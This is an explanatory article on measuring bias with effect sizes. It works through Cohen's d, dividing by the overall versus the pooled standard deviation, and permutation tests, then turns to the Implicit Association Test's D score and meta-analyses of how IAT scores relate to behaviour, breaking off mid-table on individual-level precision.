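# Measuring bias with effect sizes, from the Implicit Association Test and word embeddings to the outputs of machine-learning systems

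## What is an effect size, and how is Cohen's d calculated?

An effect size measures how large a difference or an association is. Researchers usually report it alongside a significance test, which they use to show how sure they can be that there is any difference at all. Cohen's d, named after the American psychologist Jacob Cohen, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by a standard deviation, a measure of spread. Psychologists used measures of this kind to report implicit bias, meaning associations that people may hold without endorsing or even noticing them. In 2017 computer scientists applied the idea to the lists of numbers that represent words in language software, and in 2021 two computer scientists applied it to the fares that ride-hailing companies charged in different neighbourhoods of Chicago. The arithmetic is nearly the same in all three settings, but none of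 them divides by the standard deviation that Cohen used.

### Means, spread and the raw gap

Suppose two groups, each of a thousand people, take a test. In group A, half the people score 8 and half score 12. In group B, half score 10 and half score 14. The mean of a group is the sum of its scores divided by the number of scores, so A has a mean of 10 and B has a mean of 12. The raw gap is the difference between the two means in the test's own units, here 2 points.

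The variance of a group is the average squared distance of its values from their mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Everyone in group A is exactly 2 points from the mean of 10, so every squared distance is 4, the variance is 4 and the standard deviation is 2. Group B has the same spread around a higher mean. For a sample of n values, statisticians divide the sum of the squared distances by n − 1 instead of n, because the mean was calculated from the same values. This makes almost no difference in a sample of a thousand people.

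Where readers know the units, the raw gap may be enough to tell them whether 2 points is a lot. Cohen (1990), in *Things I Have Learned (So Far)*, calls plain mean differences "excellent measures of effect size" for IQ points, dollars or months of survival. But psychologists mostly work with scales invented for the purpose, whose units have no familiar meaning. Cohen's example is a questionnaire about the United Nations on which one religious group averages 280 and another 270. The ten-point gap is very small if the standard deviation within each group is 100 points, but if it is 5, the two groups overlap little.

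### Cohen's d

Cohen's remedy was to divide the raw gap by the spread within the groups:

d = (mean of B − mean of A) / pooled standard deviation

The units cancel, so d is a pure number. The ten points on the questionnaire give d = 0.1 in the first case and d = 2.0 in the second. Statisticians call any measure of this form a standardised mean difference, and the members of the family differ in which standard deviation they put underneath. Cohen's d takes the pooled one, a compromise between the two groups' own standard deviations that gives more weight to the larger group. *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes for skewed data, sets out the usual formula:

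pooled standard deviation = √[ ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) ]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups, and s₁ and s₂ are the groups' standard deviations. When the groups are the same size, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two variances. For the test scores, that is √((4 + 4)/2) = 2, so d = 2/2 = 1.0 and the means are one standard deviation apart.

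The pooled standard deviation works best when the two groups have about the same spread. If two groups of equal size had standard deviations of 1 and 3, the pooled value would be about 2.2, which describes neither group. *Meaningful Associations Redux*, a guide to effect sizes for research on adolescent brain development, warns that estimates of d are problematic in such cases.

### Why a p-value is not a measure of size

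Researchers usually judge significance by the p-value. The American Statistical Association informally defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the observed value (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*). Under the usual model, the groups do not differ, and the summary may be the difference between their means. By convention, many researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

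A small p-value is evidence against the no-difference model, but it mixes up the size of the gap with the amount of data. The t statistic, from which researchers often compute the p-value when they compare two means, makes this plain:

t = d × √( n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) )

The first factor is the effect size, and the second depends only on the number of observations. For a million records split into two equal groups, the second factor is 500. A d of 0.01 (on the test above, a gap of two hundredths of a point) gives t = 5, and chance alone would produce a t that far from zero less than once in a million tries. By contrast, a d of 0.8 with ten people in each group gives a t of about 1.8, which misses the 0.05 threshold. So with very large data sets, almost any gap is significant, and significance alone gives hardly any information about whether the gap matters.

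Cohen examined a newspaper report of a significant link between height and test scores among nearly 14,000 children. He calculated that with so many children, a correlation of 0.0278 would reach p < 0.001. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two quantities move together. If the link were that weak, and if height caused intelligence, raising a child's IQ from 100 to 130 would take about 14 extra feet of height. Cohen later looked up the journal article and found that the correlation was about 0.11, which reduces the extra height needed to three and a half feet.

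### Small, medium and large

Cohen proposed that researchers call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The labels were meant to help them plan experiments, because choosing how many people to recruit requires a guess at the size of the effect, and researchers found that guess hard to make. According to *A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992), an 80 per cent chance of reaching significance at the 0.05 level requires 393 people in each group for a small difference, 64 for a medium one and 26 for a large one.

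Cohen acknowledged that he set the values for small, medium and large effects subjectively. He meant a medium effect to be "visible to the naked eye of a careful observer", a small one to be noticeably smaller but not trivial, and a large one to be as far above medium as small is below it. On an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15, a medium difference is 7.5 points. He also illustrated the three sizes with differences in girls' heights. The difference between 15- and 16-year-olds, about half an inch, is small. The difference between 14- and 18-year-olds, an inch, is medium, and the difference between 13- and 18-year-olds is large.

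Cohen attached warnings to his benchmarks that later users have often dropped. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* quotes a passage in which he wrote that "small" and "large" are relative to the field and even to the research method. He preferred that researchers compare a result with earlier ones in the same area. *Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude* quotes him as saying that the benchmarks were for use "only when no better basis" was available.

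Some researchers have followed that advice by compiling benchmarks for individual fields. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* cites values of 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65 for social psychology, so a d of 0.5, which is medium on Cohen's scale, is well above the middle of that field. *Denouncing* rejects this approach too, and cites recommendations to interpret an effect within its own study. That seems right for judging importance, because a ranking among published effects shows how unusual an effect is, not how much it matters. Lakens's primer, *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives a counterexample to Cohen's labels: a programme that reliably lowered suicide rates with a d of only 0.1 would have large consequences. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* points out that frequency matters too, since a small effect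 that recurs often may add up to more than a large one that seldom occurs.

### What d means for two people picked at random

If both groups follow the normal distribution (the symmetrical bell curve) with the same spread, d can be converted into measures of how individuals in the two groups compare, such as the overlap and the probability of superiority. The overlap is the share of each curve's area that lies under the other. The probability of superiority is the chance that a random member of the group with the higher average exceeds a random member of the other group.

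| d | Overlap of the two curves | Share of the lower group below the higher group's mean | Chance that a random member of the higher group exceeds one of the lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 58% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 69% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 79% | 71% |
| 1.0 | 62% | 84% | 76% |

The last column is Φ(d/√2), where Φ stands for the share of a normal curve that lies below a given point. The √2 comes in because the difference between two random draws varies more than a single draw does, by exactly that factor. The overlap is 2Φ(−d/2), since the curves cross halfway between the means. (Cohen's own tables list 33 per cent non-overlap at d = 0.5, which looks like a contradiction of the 80 per cent. He was counting non-overlap as a share of the combined area of both curves.)

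These figures tend to make effects look less impressive than the labels do. *Investigative Interviewing Research*, a paper on methods for questioning suspects and witnesses, describes a hypothetical cue on which truth tellers outscore liars by a medium d of 0.5. A random truth teller would then outscore a random liar 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Although the average difference is real, an interviewer who used the cue to judge one person would still often be wrong.

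The table's percentages assume that each group's scores follow a bell curve. The scores in the test example don't, but we can count the pairings directly. B's 14 is higher than both of A's scores and B's 10 is higher only than the 8, so B scores higher in three of the four pairings, or 75 per cent. The table gives 76 per cent for d = 1.0, which is close by luck. The table can be further off for data with a long tail on one side.

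### Dividing by the overall standard deviation

Another way to standardise the same gap is to divide it by the standard deviation of all the values together, regardless of group. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, used this method in their revised scoring of the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task from which psychologists infer associations. They named the result D, with a capital letter to mark both its similarity to Cohen's d and the difference. The word-embedding test of 2017 and the Chicago fares study also divide by the overall standard deviation.

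The overall standard deviation is larger than the pooled one whenever the group means differ, because it includes the gap between the groups as well as the spread within them. In the test example, the overall mean is 11. The scores 8, 12, 10 and 14 differ from it by 3, 1, 1 and 3 points, and the squares of these differences, 9, 1, 1 and 9, average 5. The overall standard deviation is therefore √5, or about 2.24, and the effect size for the same scores falls from 1.0 to 2/2.24 = 0.89.

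In general, the overall variance equals the variance within the groups plus the variance of the group means around the overall mean. With two equal groups each mean lies half the raw gap from the centre, so the second part is the square of half the gap. Dividing through by the within-group standard deviation gives

effect size with the overall divisor = d / √(1 + d²/4)

Dividing by the overall standard deviation barely changes a small effect size but greatly reduces a large one. A Cohen's d of 0.5 becomes 0.49, while a d of 2 becomes 1.41, a d of 4 becomes 1.79 and a d of 10 becomes 1.96. The result can never exceed 2, however far apart the groups are, whereas Cohen's d has no upper limit. This matters when comparing the result with Cohen's benchmarks. The two scales nearly agree at 0.8, which corresponds to a Cohen's d of 0.87, but a result of 1.8 corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 4.1.

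As the spread within the groups shrinks towards zero, the effect size approaches its ceiling of 2, however small the raw gap is. *Implications of the Implicit Association Test D-Transformation for Psychological Assessment* (2015) documents this for the IAT, where everybody would get an extreme score if response times had no random noise.

When the groups are unequal, with shares p and q of the total, the formula becomes

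effect size with the overall divisor = d / √(1 + pq·d²)

When the groups are the same size, p = q = ½, which gives the earlier version. If one group makes up a tenth of the total, pq is 0.09, a d of 1.0 becomes 0.96, and the ceiling rises to about 3.3. So two cities with the same gap between groups and the same spread within each group could get different effect sizes only because the groups make up different shares of their populations.

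### The permutation test

Any of these effect sizes could have arisen by chance, and a permutation test checks for this without assuming that the data follow a bell curve. If the groups did not differ, the labels A and B would be arbitrary, and reassigning them at random should produce gaps about as large as the observed one. The analyst shuffles the labels, recomputes the gap, and repeats this many thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the observed one.

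If two people in group A score 8 and 12, and two in group B score 10 and 14, there are six ways to assign the group labels. In two of them, B's mean is at least 2 points higher than A's, so p is one third. With a thousand people in each group and the same pattern of scores, the raw gap is still 2 points, but shuffling the labels would almost never put B that far ahead.

Researchers on bias have applied this arithmetic to three kinds of number: response times, similarities between words, and prices.

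## How did the Implicit Association Test turn response times into a measure of bias?

*Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the IAT with a thought experiment. You say "hello" to male faces and names and "goodbye" to female faces and names, as fast as you can. This is easy. Then the rule for names changes, so that "hello" goes with male faces and female names. Now you will slow down or make mistakes, because you already associate male names with male faces. The size of the slowdown measures the strength of that association. To measure attitudes, the IAT keeps this design but has people sort pleasant and unpleasant words alongside the names of two groups.

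### The five steps

In the race version of the test, participants rest one forefinger on a left-hand key and the other on a right-hand key. Words appear on the screen one at a time, and participants press the key for each word's category.

| Step | Name in the 1998 paper | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial target-concept discrimination | Black names (Latonya, Ebony) | White names (Meredith, Katie) |
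| 2 | Associated attribute discrimination | Pleasant words (lucky, gift) | Unpleasant words (poison, grief) |
| 3 | Initial combined task | Black names and pleasant words | White names and unpleasant words |
| 4 | Reversed target-concept discrimination | White names | Black names |
| 5 | Reversed combined task | White names and pleasant words | Black names and unpleasant words |

Steps 1, 2 and 4 teach the rules. In steps 3 and 5, the names alternate with the pleasant and unpleasant words, so participants must apply two rules with the same two keys. Someone who associates pleasant things more with White people than with Black people should find step 5 easier than step 3. The IAT effect is the difference between the average response times in these two steps. Half the participants do the two combinations in the opposite order.

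The effect is relative, so a person may be faster in step 5 because of warm feelings about White people, cold feelings about Black people, or both. Some researchers tried to separate these feelings by analysing only the trials (single key presses) for one of the groups. In a 2005 follow-up with Brian Nosek as first author, Greenwald and colleagues tested this approach and concluded that it does not produce separate measures.

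### The three experiments of 1998

For the first experiment, Greenwald and colleagues chose categories on which they expected nearly everyone to agree. Thirty-two students sorted flowers and insects in one test, and musical instruments and weapons in another. They were faster when flowers or instruments shared a key with pleasant words. The gap averaged 129 milliseconds (ms) for students who did the harder combination first and 223 ms for those who did the easier one first. The paper reports effect sizes of d = 0.78 and d = 2.30, respectively, so the effect was nearly three times as large when the easier combination came first.

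The researchers used the pooled standard deviation of the two conditions as the divisor for those two figures. Elsewhere in the paper, they divided the average IAT effect by the standard deviation of the students' individual effects, which gave d = 1.35 for flowers and insects and 1.66 for instruments and weapons.

The second experiment tested 16 Korean American and 15 Japanese American students, whom the researchers expected to disagree because Japan had occupied Korea from 1905 to 1945. The students sorted Korean and Japanese surnames, and each group tended to be faster when its own names shared a key with pleasant words. The effect averaged 105 ms with full Japanese names and 93 ms with Japanese names cut to the length of the Korean ones. The printed d values, 1.88 and 2.04, measure the distance between the two groups' average scores, so Greenwald and colleagues halved them before comparing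 them with the other experiments, which compared a single group's average with zero.

In the third experiment, 26 White students sorted names that other students had judged typical of Black or White Americans. They were on average 179 ms faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words than when Black names did. The effect size was −1.30 for male names and −1.03 for female names, with negative values meaning a preference for White. On a questionnaire with scales such as "beautiful" to "ugly", 19 of the 26 reported no difference or a preference for Black people. Only one of the 26 had an IAT score showing a preference for Black.

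Greenwald and colleagues took this as a sign that the test can reveal attitudes that people disavow. They also considered whether familiarity could explain the result, since White students know White names better and people tend to like what is familiar. The first experiment counts against familiarity as a full explanation of the IAT effect, because the insect and weapon words are more common in English than the flower and instrument words. Familiarity may still have played a part in the results for names.

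### The first scoring rule

People sometimes press a key before taking in the word, or lose concentration for several seconds. Under the 1998 rule, the researchers therefore counted times below 300 ms as 300 ms and times above 3,000 ms as 3,000 ms. They also dropped the first two trials of each block. They then took the logarithm of each remaining time, averaged the logarithms within each combined task, and subtracted one average from the other.

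Taking logarithms reduces the influence of very slow responses and turns ratios between response times into differences. For flowers and insects, the average difference in logarithms was 0.234, which means that responses were about 26 per cent slower in the harder combination. For Black and White male names, it was 0.181, or about 20 per cent slower. In milliseconds, the race effect was slightly larger than the effects in the first experiment. It was smaller in logarithms, because the same number of milliseconds is a smaller proportion of a slower response, and it was also smaller in d.

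So the choice of scale could change which bias looked larger, and the 1998 paper gave no theoretical reason to favour one scale over another. In 2003, Greenwald, Nosek and Mahzarin Banaji wrote that the main justification for the first scoring rule had been that it usually gave the largest effect sizes. That is a weak reason, because a score can produce a larger d either by having less random noise or by picking up some irrelevant influence that pushes everyone in the same direction. In the same paper, they warned that picking whichever score gives the largest effect "will inevitably bias effect size estimates".

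### How the D score was chosen

The 2003 paper used far more data. The researchers had run a public website at Yale since 1998, and by May 2002 visitors had completed about 1.2 million tests. The paper analysed four versions of the test: young and old, Black and White, gender and science, and George W. Bush and Al Gore, the candidates in the 2000 presidential election. Most visitors had also answered direct questions about their preferences.

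The researchers compared five ways of scoring the difference between the combined tasks: medians, means, logarithms, reciprocals and D. They gave the most weight to whether a score correlated with people's self-reports and whether it was independent of their overall speed. Later checks included whether two parts of the same test agreed, whether the score reflected tendencies already known in the population, and whether it was little affected by block order and earlier practice.

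The first criterion, a stronger correlation with questionnaires, may seem odd for a test meant to reveal what questionnaires miss. In 1998, weak correlations with questionnaires had served as evidence that the IAT measured something different. The 2003 paper answered that height and weight are also different, yet measuring height more precisely strengthens its correlation with weight. This analogy works only if the associations influence both the test and the questionnaire, which the paper acknowledges is an assumption. The correlation would also rise if the new score picked up some other shared influence, such as a wish to make a good impression, but the authors saw no plausible reason to think that it did.

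The older scores did badly on the second criterion because they depended heavily on how fast people responded. The researchers took 5,202 people who strongly supported Bush or Gore and sorted them into twenty groups by speed. There is no obvious reason why slow supporters should prefer their candidate more strongly than fast ones. But when the score was a plain difference in milliseconds, the slowest group's average score was almost six times that of the fastest. With logarithms the ratio was 2.8 to 1, and with D it was 1.4 to 1. Reciprocals did slightly better, at about 1.3 to 1, but they correlated poorly with self-reports.

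D reduces the problem because slow responders' times usually also vary more. If one person takes twice as long as another on every trial, both the gap and the standard deviation double, and D stays the same. Logarithms would handle that case too, but the ratio of 2.8 shows that slow responders' gaps grew by more than their overall times did.

### Calculating D

By 2003 each combination had a practice block of 20 trials and a test block of 40. The recommended procedure is as follows.

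1. Take all the trials from the combined tasks, including the practice trials that the first rule ignored. Discard responses over 10,000 ms, and exclude anyone who took less than 300 ms on more than a tenth of trials.
2. Calculate the overall standard deviation of the times in the two practice blocks together, and do the same for the two test blocks.
3. Replace the time for each wrong answer with that block's average for correct answers plus 600 ms.
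4. Average the times in each block. Subtract one combination's average from the other's, once for the practice blocks and once for the test blocks.
5. Divide each difference by its standard deviation from step 2, and average the two results.

The paper's table calls the divisor "pooled", because all the trials go into one pool, but it is the overall standard deviation.

Suppose a person averages 700 ms in one combination and 850 ms in the other, and the overall standard deviation is 300 ms. Then

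D = (850 − 700) / 300 = 0.5

If the test blocks gave 0.5 and the practice blocks gave 0.6, the final score would be their average, 0.55. A second person with the same 150 ms gap but a smaller standard deviation of 200 ms would score 0.75 in the test blocks. D divides the gap by the person's own standard deviation, so a high score can come from a wide gap or from very regular responses.

Step 3 penalizes errors because error rates also reflect people's preferences. Strong supporters of Bush or Gore made errors on 12.4 per cent of trials when their own candidate shared a key with unpleasant words, and on 5.5 per cent when he shared one with pleasant words. At those rates, a 600 ms penalty widens the gap by about 41 ms. The website's program waited for the right answer, which made error trials about 500 ms longer, so it did not need an added penalty. The exact size of the penalty matters little,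 since twice the block's standard deviation worked about as well as 600 ms.

Across the four tests, the average correlation with self-reports was 0.35 under the first rule and 0.44 under a version of D, so a study would need 39 people instead of 63 to detect it. D was somewhat more sensitive to block order in the age and gender–science tests, but it has done well in later comparisons. *Understanding and Using the Brief Implicit Association Test* (Nosek, Bar-Anan and colleagues, 2014) found that D outperformed means, logarithms and reciprocals on a shorter version of the task. *Should We Stop Looking for a Better Scoring Algorithm* (Richetin, Costantini and colleagues, 2015) tried 420 combinations of scoring choices and still recommended D, with small changes such as replacing extreme times instead of deleting them.

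Better scoring does not explain why people slow down. Dolan (2026), in *New study challenges the core assumption*, reports on an analysis of 109,000 sessions across 39 topics, which suggests that conscious effort to avoid mistakes drives IAT scores more than automatic associations do. The D score's divisor corrects for people who are slow throughout, but it cannot remove the extra time people take when they become more careful only on the hard combination.

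### One person's D and a group's d

D describes one person. To describe a group, researchers average everyone's D and divide by the standard deviation of those scores, which measures how much people differ from one another:

group-level d = average D / standard deviation of D across people

The 2005 follow-up by Greenwald and colleagues gives both numbers for tests that thousands of people took online between November 2001 and October 2002.

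| Test | Average D | Standard deviation of D | Group-level d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young over old | 0.62 | 0.46 | 1.35 |
| White over Black | 0.52 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Men with science, women with liberal arts | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Straight over gay | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Bush and Gore | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

On the race test, the typical gap was about half the standard deviation of a person's own response times, so the average visitor's D would count as medium by Cohen's benchmarks. The group's d would count as large, because the average score was about one standard deviation from zero, measured by how much scores varied between visitors. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 85 per cent of visitors were on the pro-White side of zero.

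The election test has a group-level d close to zero, but its scores vary more than those of any other test in the table. Many visitors had sizeable scores in one direction or the other, and these cancelled out in the average.

The group-level d also depends on the scoring. In the data behind the 2003 paper, the race test produced a d of 0.82 under the first rule and 1.00 under D. Both rules scored the same visitors' key presses, although D also used their practice trials. On the age test, d rose from 1.08 to about 1.39. Differences in d between IAT studies from before and after 2003 may therefore be partly due to the change in scoring rules.

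### "Slight", "moderate" and "strong"

At the end of the test, visitors to the website were told that they had shown a "strong", "medium" or "slight" association, or "little or no" association. According to a footnote in the 2003 paper by Greenwald and colleagues, the first three labels matched Cohen's benchmarks for large, medium and small effects. Project Implicit, the non-profit organisation that now runs the site, uses "slight", "moderate" and "strong". It says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it chose these words from scientific conventions for describing effect sizes.

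Researchers later used lower cut-offs than Cohen's 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. *Unconscious bias in students of health professions* counts a D above 0.15 as a slight preference, above 0.35 as moderate and above 0.65 as strong. *Implicit attitudes towards older people among paid and unpaid caregivers* uses nearly the same values. But there is no single standard. *Implementing multiple implicit association tests in Qualtrics*, a guide for researchers, calls scores up to 0.2 small, those from 0.2 to 0.5 moderate and those above 0.8 large, with no label for those between 0.5 and 0.8. The person with a D of 0.75 in the example above, who has a strong preference under the first scheme, would therefore get no label under the guide's.

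Cohen's benchmarks compare a gap with the variation among people, whereas D compares it with the variation in one person's response times. A D of 0.65 means that one combination slowed a person down by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Calling that a strong preference makes a claim about the person's attitude that the arithmetic does not support. Replication Index's *Why You Should Not Trust Your Project Implicit Feedback* objects that the labels look like an individual diagnosis. Project Implicit itself advises people not to treat a single result as permanent, and notes that scores can change from one attempt to the next. Both the objection and the advice seem right, but visitors see the label before the advice.

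### What the largest data sets show

Ratliff and Smith (2024) report in *The Implicit Association Test* that visitors to Project Implicit's site had completed more than 40 million IATs by late 2023. About 67 per cent of visitors had scores showing some bias towards White people over Black people. In the 2022 data, the figure was 73 per cent among White participants and 41 per cent among Black participants. The visitors were volunteers, not a representative sample, although Ratliff and Smith cite growing evidence that nationally representative samples give similar results.

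Charlesworth and Banaji (2022), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, analysed 7.1 million tests of implicit and self-reported attitudes that people in the United States took between 2007 and 2020. Average implicit bias fell by 65 per cent for sexuality, 26 per cent for race and 25 per cent for skin tone, but hardly changed for age, disability and body weight.

In the newest figures, by contrast, bias increased on all seven topics studied. Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, added 2.5 million respondents from 2021 to 2024 and adjusted for changes in who took the tests. The largest increases were for sexuality, transgender identity, race and skin tone, where implicit bias rose by 6 to 13 per cent. A 13 per cent rise would take an average D of 0.30 to about 0.34, and a person with either score would be labelled "slight" under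 the cut-offs of 0.15, 0.35 and 0.65.

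## What does a large IAT effect say about how people behave?

The group-level d of 1.02 on the race test describes only how fast visitors sorted words. To find out whether visitors with high scores treat Black people worse than visitors with low scores do, researchers have to record how people behave and correlate that behaviour with their scores.

A large d is compatible with any correlation between IAT scores and behaviour. Suppose a software fault added 0.5 to everybody's D. The average on the race test would rise from 0.52 to 1.02, and the group-level d would double from about 1 to 2. The correlation with behaviour would stay the same, because the differences between people's scores would not change. Conversely, the Bush and Gore test had a d of almost zero, yet its scores could predict votes very well.

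A correlation between IAT scores and discrimination is easier to picture as the share of people with above-average scores who also discriminate more than average. If scores and behaviour both follow bell curves, that share is 50 per cent when the correlation is zero, 53 per cent when it is 0.10, 54 per cent when it is 0.14, and 59 per cent when it is 0.27.

### Scores and conduct

Greenwald, Poehlman, Uhlmann and Banaji published the first large meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) in 2009. They collected 122 reports with 184 samples and found an average correlation of 0.274 between IAT scores and the outcomes the original researchers had tried to predict. These outcomes fell into nine areas, including consumer choices, voting, drug use and the treatment of other racial groups. For tests about Black and White people, the average correlation was 0.236, about twice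 the figure for questionnaires. But in seven of the nine areas, questionnaires predicted outcomes better than the IAT did.

*Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) looked only at race and ethnicity. It analysed 298 correlations from 86 samples and found an average correlation of 0.14 for the IAT and 0.12 for questionnaires. It also separated the outcomes by type.

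| What researchers measured | Example | Number of correlations | Average correlation with IAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of other people | Ratings of academic ability | 138 | 0.13 |
| Subtle behaviour | Body posture in a conversation | 96 | 0.07 |
| Brain activity | Scans while people processed information about a group member | 26 | 0.42 |
| Political preferences | Support for affirmative action | 21 | 0.13 |
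| Open behaviour towards others | Choosing a partner for a task | 11 | 0.14 |
| Response times | Speed in a simulated shooting task | 6 | 0.19 |

The highest figure is for brain activity, which Oswald and colleagues do not regard as behaviour, and it comes from only eight samples. The lowest is for subtle behaviour, such as posture and facial expression, which is surprising because many theorists expected implicit bias to show most clearly in what people do without thinking.

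In *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) concluded that the second average was much lower than the first mainly because the two teams chose different correlations. The 2009 team had included only correlations that theory or the original researchers gave some reason to expect. Oswald and colleagues included any outcome that arguably measured discrimination. Their data included 33 correlations between race IAT scores and people's judgements or treatment of White people, which averaged −0.02. When Greenwald and colleagues applied the 2009 rules to the 2013 data, the average for the race tests rose to 0.20.

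The 2009 rule makes sense if the aim is to check whether scores predict what theory says they should. But researchers can decide what they expected after seeing the results. The near-zero figure for White people is also a problem for the test, because a race IAT score depends as much on associations with White people as with Black people. Greenwald and colleagues concede that there is no strong theoretical reason for the score to predict the treatment of only one group.

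A later team that included Greenwald and Banaji had far more data. In *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018) pooled 217 reports on 36,071 people. They defined behaviour broadly, including voting, academic performance, criminal sentencing decisions and the allocation of resources. To keep their estimate cautious, they even included a study that tried to predict smoking from racial bias. The standard IAT's average correlation with behaviour was 0.10.

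Kurdi and colleagues consider any single average misleading because the results varied so much. They estimate that the true correlation in a comparable study could lie anywhere between −0.14 and 0.32. The average correlation was highest, at 0.37, when researchers had set out to study the link between IAT scores and behavior, used the standard IAT with sharply opposed attributes, compared the treatment of two groups, and chose an outcome close to what the test measured. Only 13 results met all those conditions. At the other extreme, the average was 0.02. The typical study had 40 participants, enough to reliably detect a correlation of 0.43 but not one much smaller. The team wrote that many of the studies "should never have been undertaken".

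### Changing the score

A correlation does not show that the associations cause the behaviour. If they do, changing people's scores should change their behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) pooled 492 studies with 87,418 participants in which researchers tried to change scores on the IAT and similar tests. The studies covered topics such as race and addiction and compared many procedures. The team therefore used network meta-analysis, which can compare two procedures that no study has tested side by side, as long as other studies link them.

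Scores did change, though often by a d of less than 0.3. Changes in behaviour were generally trivial, and the changes in scores did not account for them. This is only weak evidence that the associations have no effect on behaviour, because a weak causal link would also produce trivial changes. If the correlation between scores and behaviour is 0.14 and the link is entirely causal, lowering scores by 0.3 standard deviations would change behaviour by 0.3 × 0.14, or about 0.04 standard deviations. A single experiment would need roughly 9,000 people in each group to reliably detect a change that small.

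Calvin Lai, one of the lead authors, also points out that the data are limited, since most of the studies tested brief interventions on university students. According to Neuroscience News' *Change the bias, change the behavior?*, he thinks that only carefully controlled new studies can separate the possible explanations. The findings cast doubt on short training sessions that promise to improve behavior by shifting IAT scores, but they tell us much less about associations that people build up over years.

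### Small correlations and large numbers

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek accept that the correlations are small but argue that small effects matter when they apply to many people, or repeatedly to the same people. They borrow an example from the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, a large trial among male doctors in which aspirin cut the rate of heart attacks from 2.16 to 1.27 per cent. This is a correlation of only 0.035, but the researchers stopped the trial early because the benefit was so clear.

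A small difference in treatment can produce a large gap over repeated decisions. Suppose that members of the majority get through each of 25 independent decisions with probability 0.99, and members of a minority with probability 0.98. The chance of getting through all 25 is 0.99²⁵, or 78 per cent, for the majority and 0.98²⁵, or 60 per cent, for the minority. The gap grows from one percentage point to more than 17, although the correlation between group and outcome in any one decision is only 0.041.

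To illustrate an effect on many people, the three authors imagine that every police officer in New York takes the race IAT. They combine the 2013 correlation for race with official figures on how much more often the police stopped Black residents than White ones. If all officers scored one standard deviation below the average instead of one above it, the racial difference in stops would shrink by 9,976 a year, or 5.7 per cent of all stops. With the 2009 correlation, the reduction would be 15,908.

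Oswald and colleagues replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that every meta-analysis shows the IAT to be a poor predictor, even in controlled laboratory settings. They argued that the thought experiments depend on "untested and arguably untenable assumptions". The police example supports this criticism, because it treats the correlation as causal and uses the variation between 76 precincts in place of the variation between officers. It also assumes that the scores of an entire police force shift by two standard deviations, although the procedures Forscher and colleagues reviewed often shifted scores by less than 0.3.

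The repeated-decision example has a different gap. It starts with a difference between 98 and 99 per cent in how two groups fare, and correctly shows how such a difference accumulates. But a correlation between IAT scores and behaviour describes how decision-makers differ from one another, and the example does not connect that correlation to the difference between the groups. Greenwald and colleagues' comparison with the four-fifths rule has the same problem. Under that rule, US courts may suspect discrimination if one group gets a favourable outcome less than 80 per cent as often as another. If half of all people succeed and the groups are equal in size, the rule corresponds to a correlation of just 0.111 between group membership and outcome. This is not a standard for judging a correlation between decision-makers' IAT scores and their conduct, because it measures a different relationship.

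Evidence since 2015 has strengthened the defenders' case on one point. Oswald and colleagues objected that the thought experiments go well beyond the laboratory, but Kurdi and colleagues found nearly the same average correlation in 23 samples from real-world settings (0.09) as in laboratory samples (0.10).

According to Replication Index, a blog critical of the IAT, nobody has set a limit below which the test's correlation with behavior would count as negligible. Greenwald himself had advised psychologists in 1975 to decide in advance which effects they would treat as practically zero. Without such a limit, defenders of the test can call any positive correlation important, and critics can dismiss the same correlation as small.

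Expert witnesses in the United States have cited IAT research as evidence that unconscious bias pervades employment, and the American Bar Association has launched implicit-bias training for judges and lawyers. Mitchell and Tetlock (2018) argue that the research is inadequate for such uses.

### The margin of error on one score

The correlation between people's first and second scores on an IAT shows how repeatable the test is. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek say this retest correlation is typically between 0.5 and 0.6. Replication Index's *Defund Implicit Bias Research* (2020) cites lower figures of 0.4 for tests a few hours apart and 0.22 to 0.30 for tests a few days apart.

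Psychologists can turn the retest correlation into a margin of error for one person through the standard error of measurement:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − retest correlation)

On the race test, the standard deviation of D across people was 0.51. With a retest correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.51 × 0.71 = 0.36, so a 95 per cent interval is the score plus or minus about 0.71 (1.96 × 0.36). Someone with a D of 0.50 would have an interval from −0.21 to 1.21, which is from a slight preference for Black people to a very strong preference for White people.

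This formula gives everybody the same margin, although some people respond much more consistently than others. Cummins and Hussey (2026), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, used bootstrapping to calculate a separate margin for each person. They drew at random from the person's response times, so that the same response could come up more than once or not at all, and recalculated the score. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the spread of the scores as a measure of uncertainty. Their data came from 6,902 people who had completed an IAT on race, politics or self-esteem on Project Implicit's website.

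For the race test, they worked out typical intervals at the cut-offs that Project Implicit had used for its feedback.

| D | Meaning under the cut-offs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No bias | −0.38 to 0.38 |
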